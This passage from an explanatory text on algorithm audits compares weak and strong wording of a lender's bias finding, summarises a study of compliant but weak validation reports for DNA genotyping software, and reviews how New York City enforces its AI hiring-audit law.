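> In the spring version of the model, the postcode index caused more rejections in group A than in group B. The auditor reran a random sample of 1,000 rejected applications from each group with the postcode index set to an average value and changed nothing else. The model then approved 180 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. The difference of 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three, exceeds the agreed limit of five. The auditor chose this test based on SHAP values, but the finding does not depend on them. The lender did not provide the broker's method for calculating the index, so the auditor cannot say why the index is lower in some neighbourhoods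 or whether it predicts repayment. The auditor did not test the summer version.

The first version relies on SHAP, which can't prove that an input decided anyone's case. It also includes a legal conclusion that a court or regulator would have to reach, and a promise that an untested repair will work. It doesn't name the model version, so the lender could reply that it has since retrained the model.

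The second version would be harder to dismiss, though it may sound weaker, because the lender can rerun the same 2,000 applications and should get the same counts. A regulator who reads it also knows which document to demand next.

### Five compliant audits of DNA software

Even a careful auditor may achieve little under lax rules. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to help judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime-scene sample, which may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits the theory that the suspect contributed DNA with how well it fits the theory that someone else did. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests.

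In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), Jin, Asemota and colleagues treat the tests as audits and compare five public reports with the standard. The standard was meant to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. All five reports could be read as compliant, but none used the errors found in testing to limit the kinds of sample the software should handle.

An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. Another weakness of two of the audits is that they used the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In a New York audit that used analysts' estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused the software to miss some true contributors.

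The reports also lacked clear criteria for failure, and the laboratories explained errors when they should have decided whether the errors were acceptable. Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of other people. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", without having stated what it expected. An earlier New York report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix", the software under test. The later one claimed that trained analysts would recognise some errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether they could.

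The standard's wording allowed all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, which they can do with very little testing. It requires samples that represent the laboratory's cases, but it doesn't require the laboratory to state the range of cases it handles. Several reports described their samples only as "varying", so outsiders couldn't tell what the laboratories had tested.

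The study shows what the standard permits, which may differ from what an official assessor would accept. Jin and colleagues read unclear requirements as loosely as possible. Three of the five reports were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. All five concerned the same software and came from four laboratories, although 91 American laboratories use it. Two of the paper's authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

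In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratories' tests had shown it could handle. The tests affected these rulings because they set a limit that a judge could apply to the sample in the case. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting its results. Compliance with a weak standard can therefore make evidence look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

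Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to set its own criteria in advance, rather than have the standard impose one pass mark on all of them. The criteria should be specific enough for a test to show that the laboratory has failed to meet them. They also recommend that standards specify who must do each task and the minimum work involved, and that people such as defence lawyers help write the standards. Our lender, for example, could be required to set a maximum effect for postcode in advance and to stop using the index if a test exceeded it. An auditor's finding would then have a consequence, which it wouldn't if the lender only had to "consider the effect of postcode".

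### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require independent audits of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law sets no selection ratio below which a tool fails the audit.

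Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that thinks its recruiters give interviews as much weight as the tool can skip both the audit and the notice. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation called "null compliance" in research that Jin and colleagues summarise.

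New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day under its AI hiring law, but it has rarely enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department responsible found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication.

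The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This defence is weak because a complaints system that loses most calls will produce few complaints however many employers break the law. Candidates also can't easily complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer is using it.

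The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. These resources could help the department find missing or defective audits. A poor selection ratio still wouldn't violate Local Law 144, but a regulator could treat it as a reason to investigate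 under ordinary discrimination law.

The audits would have more force if the law set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates and required employers to repair a tool that fell below it or justify its results. The law could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to publish their reasons. If an audit then found that a tool selected women at half the rate of men, the employer would have to repair the tool or justify the difference, and the next year's audit could test whether any repair had worked.
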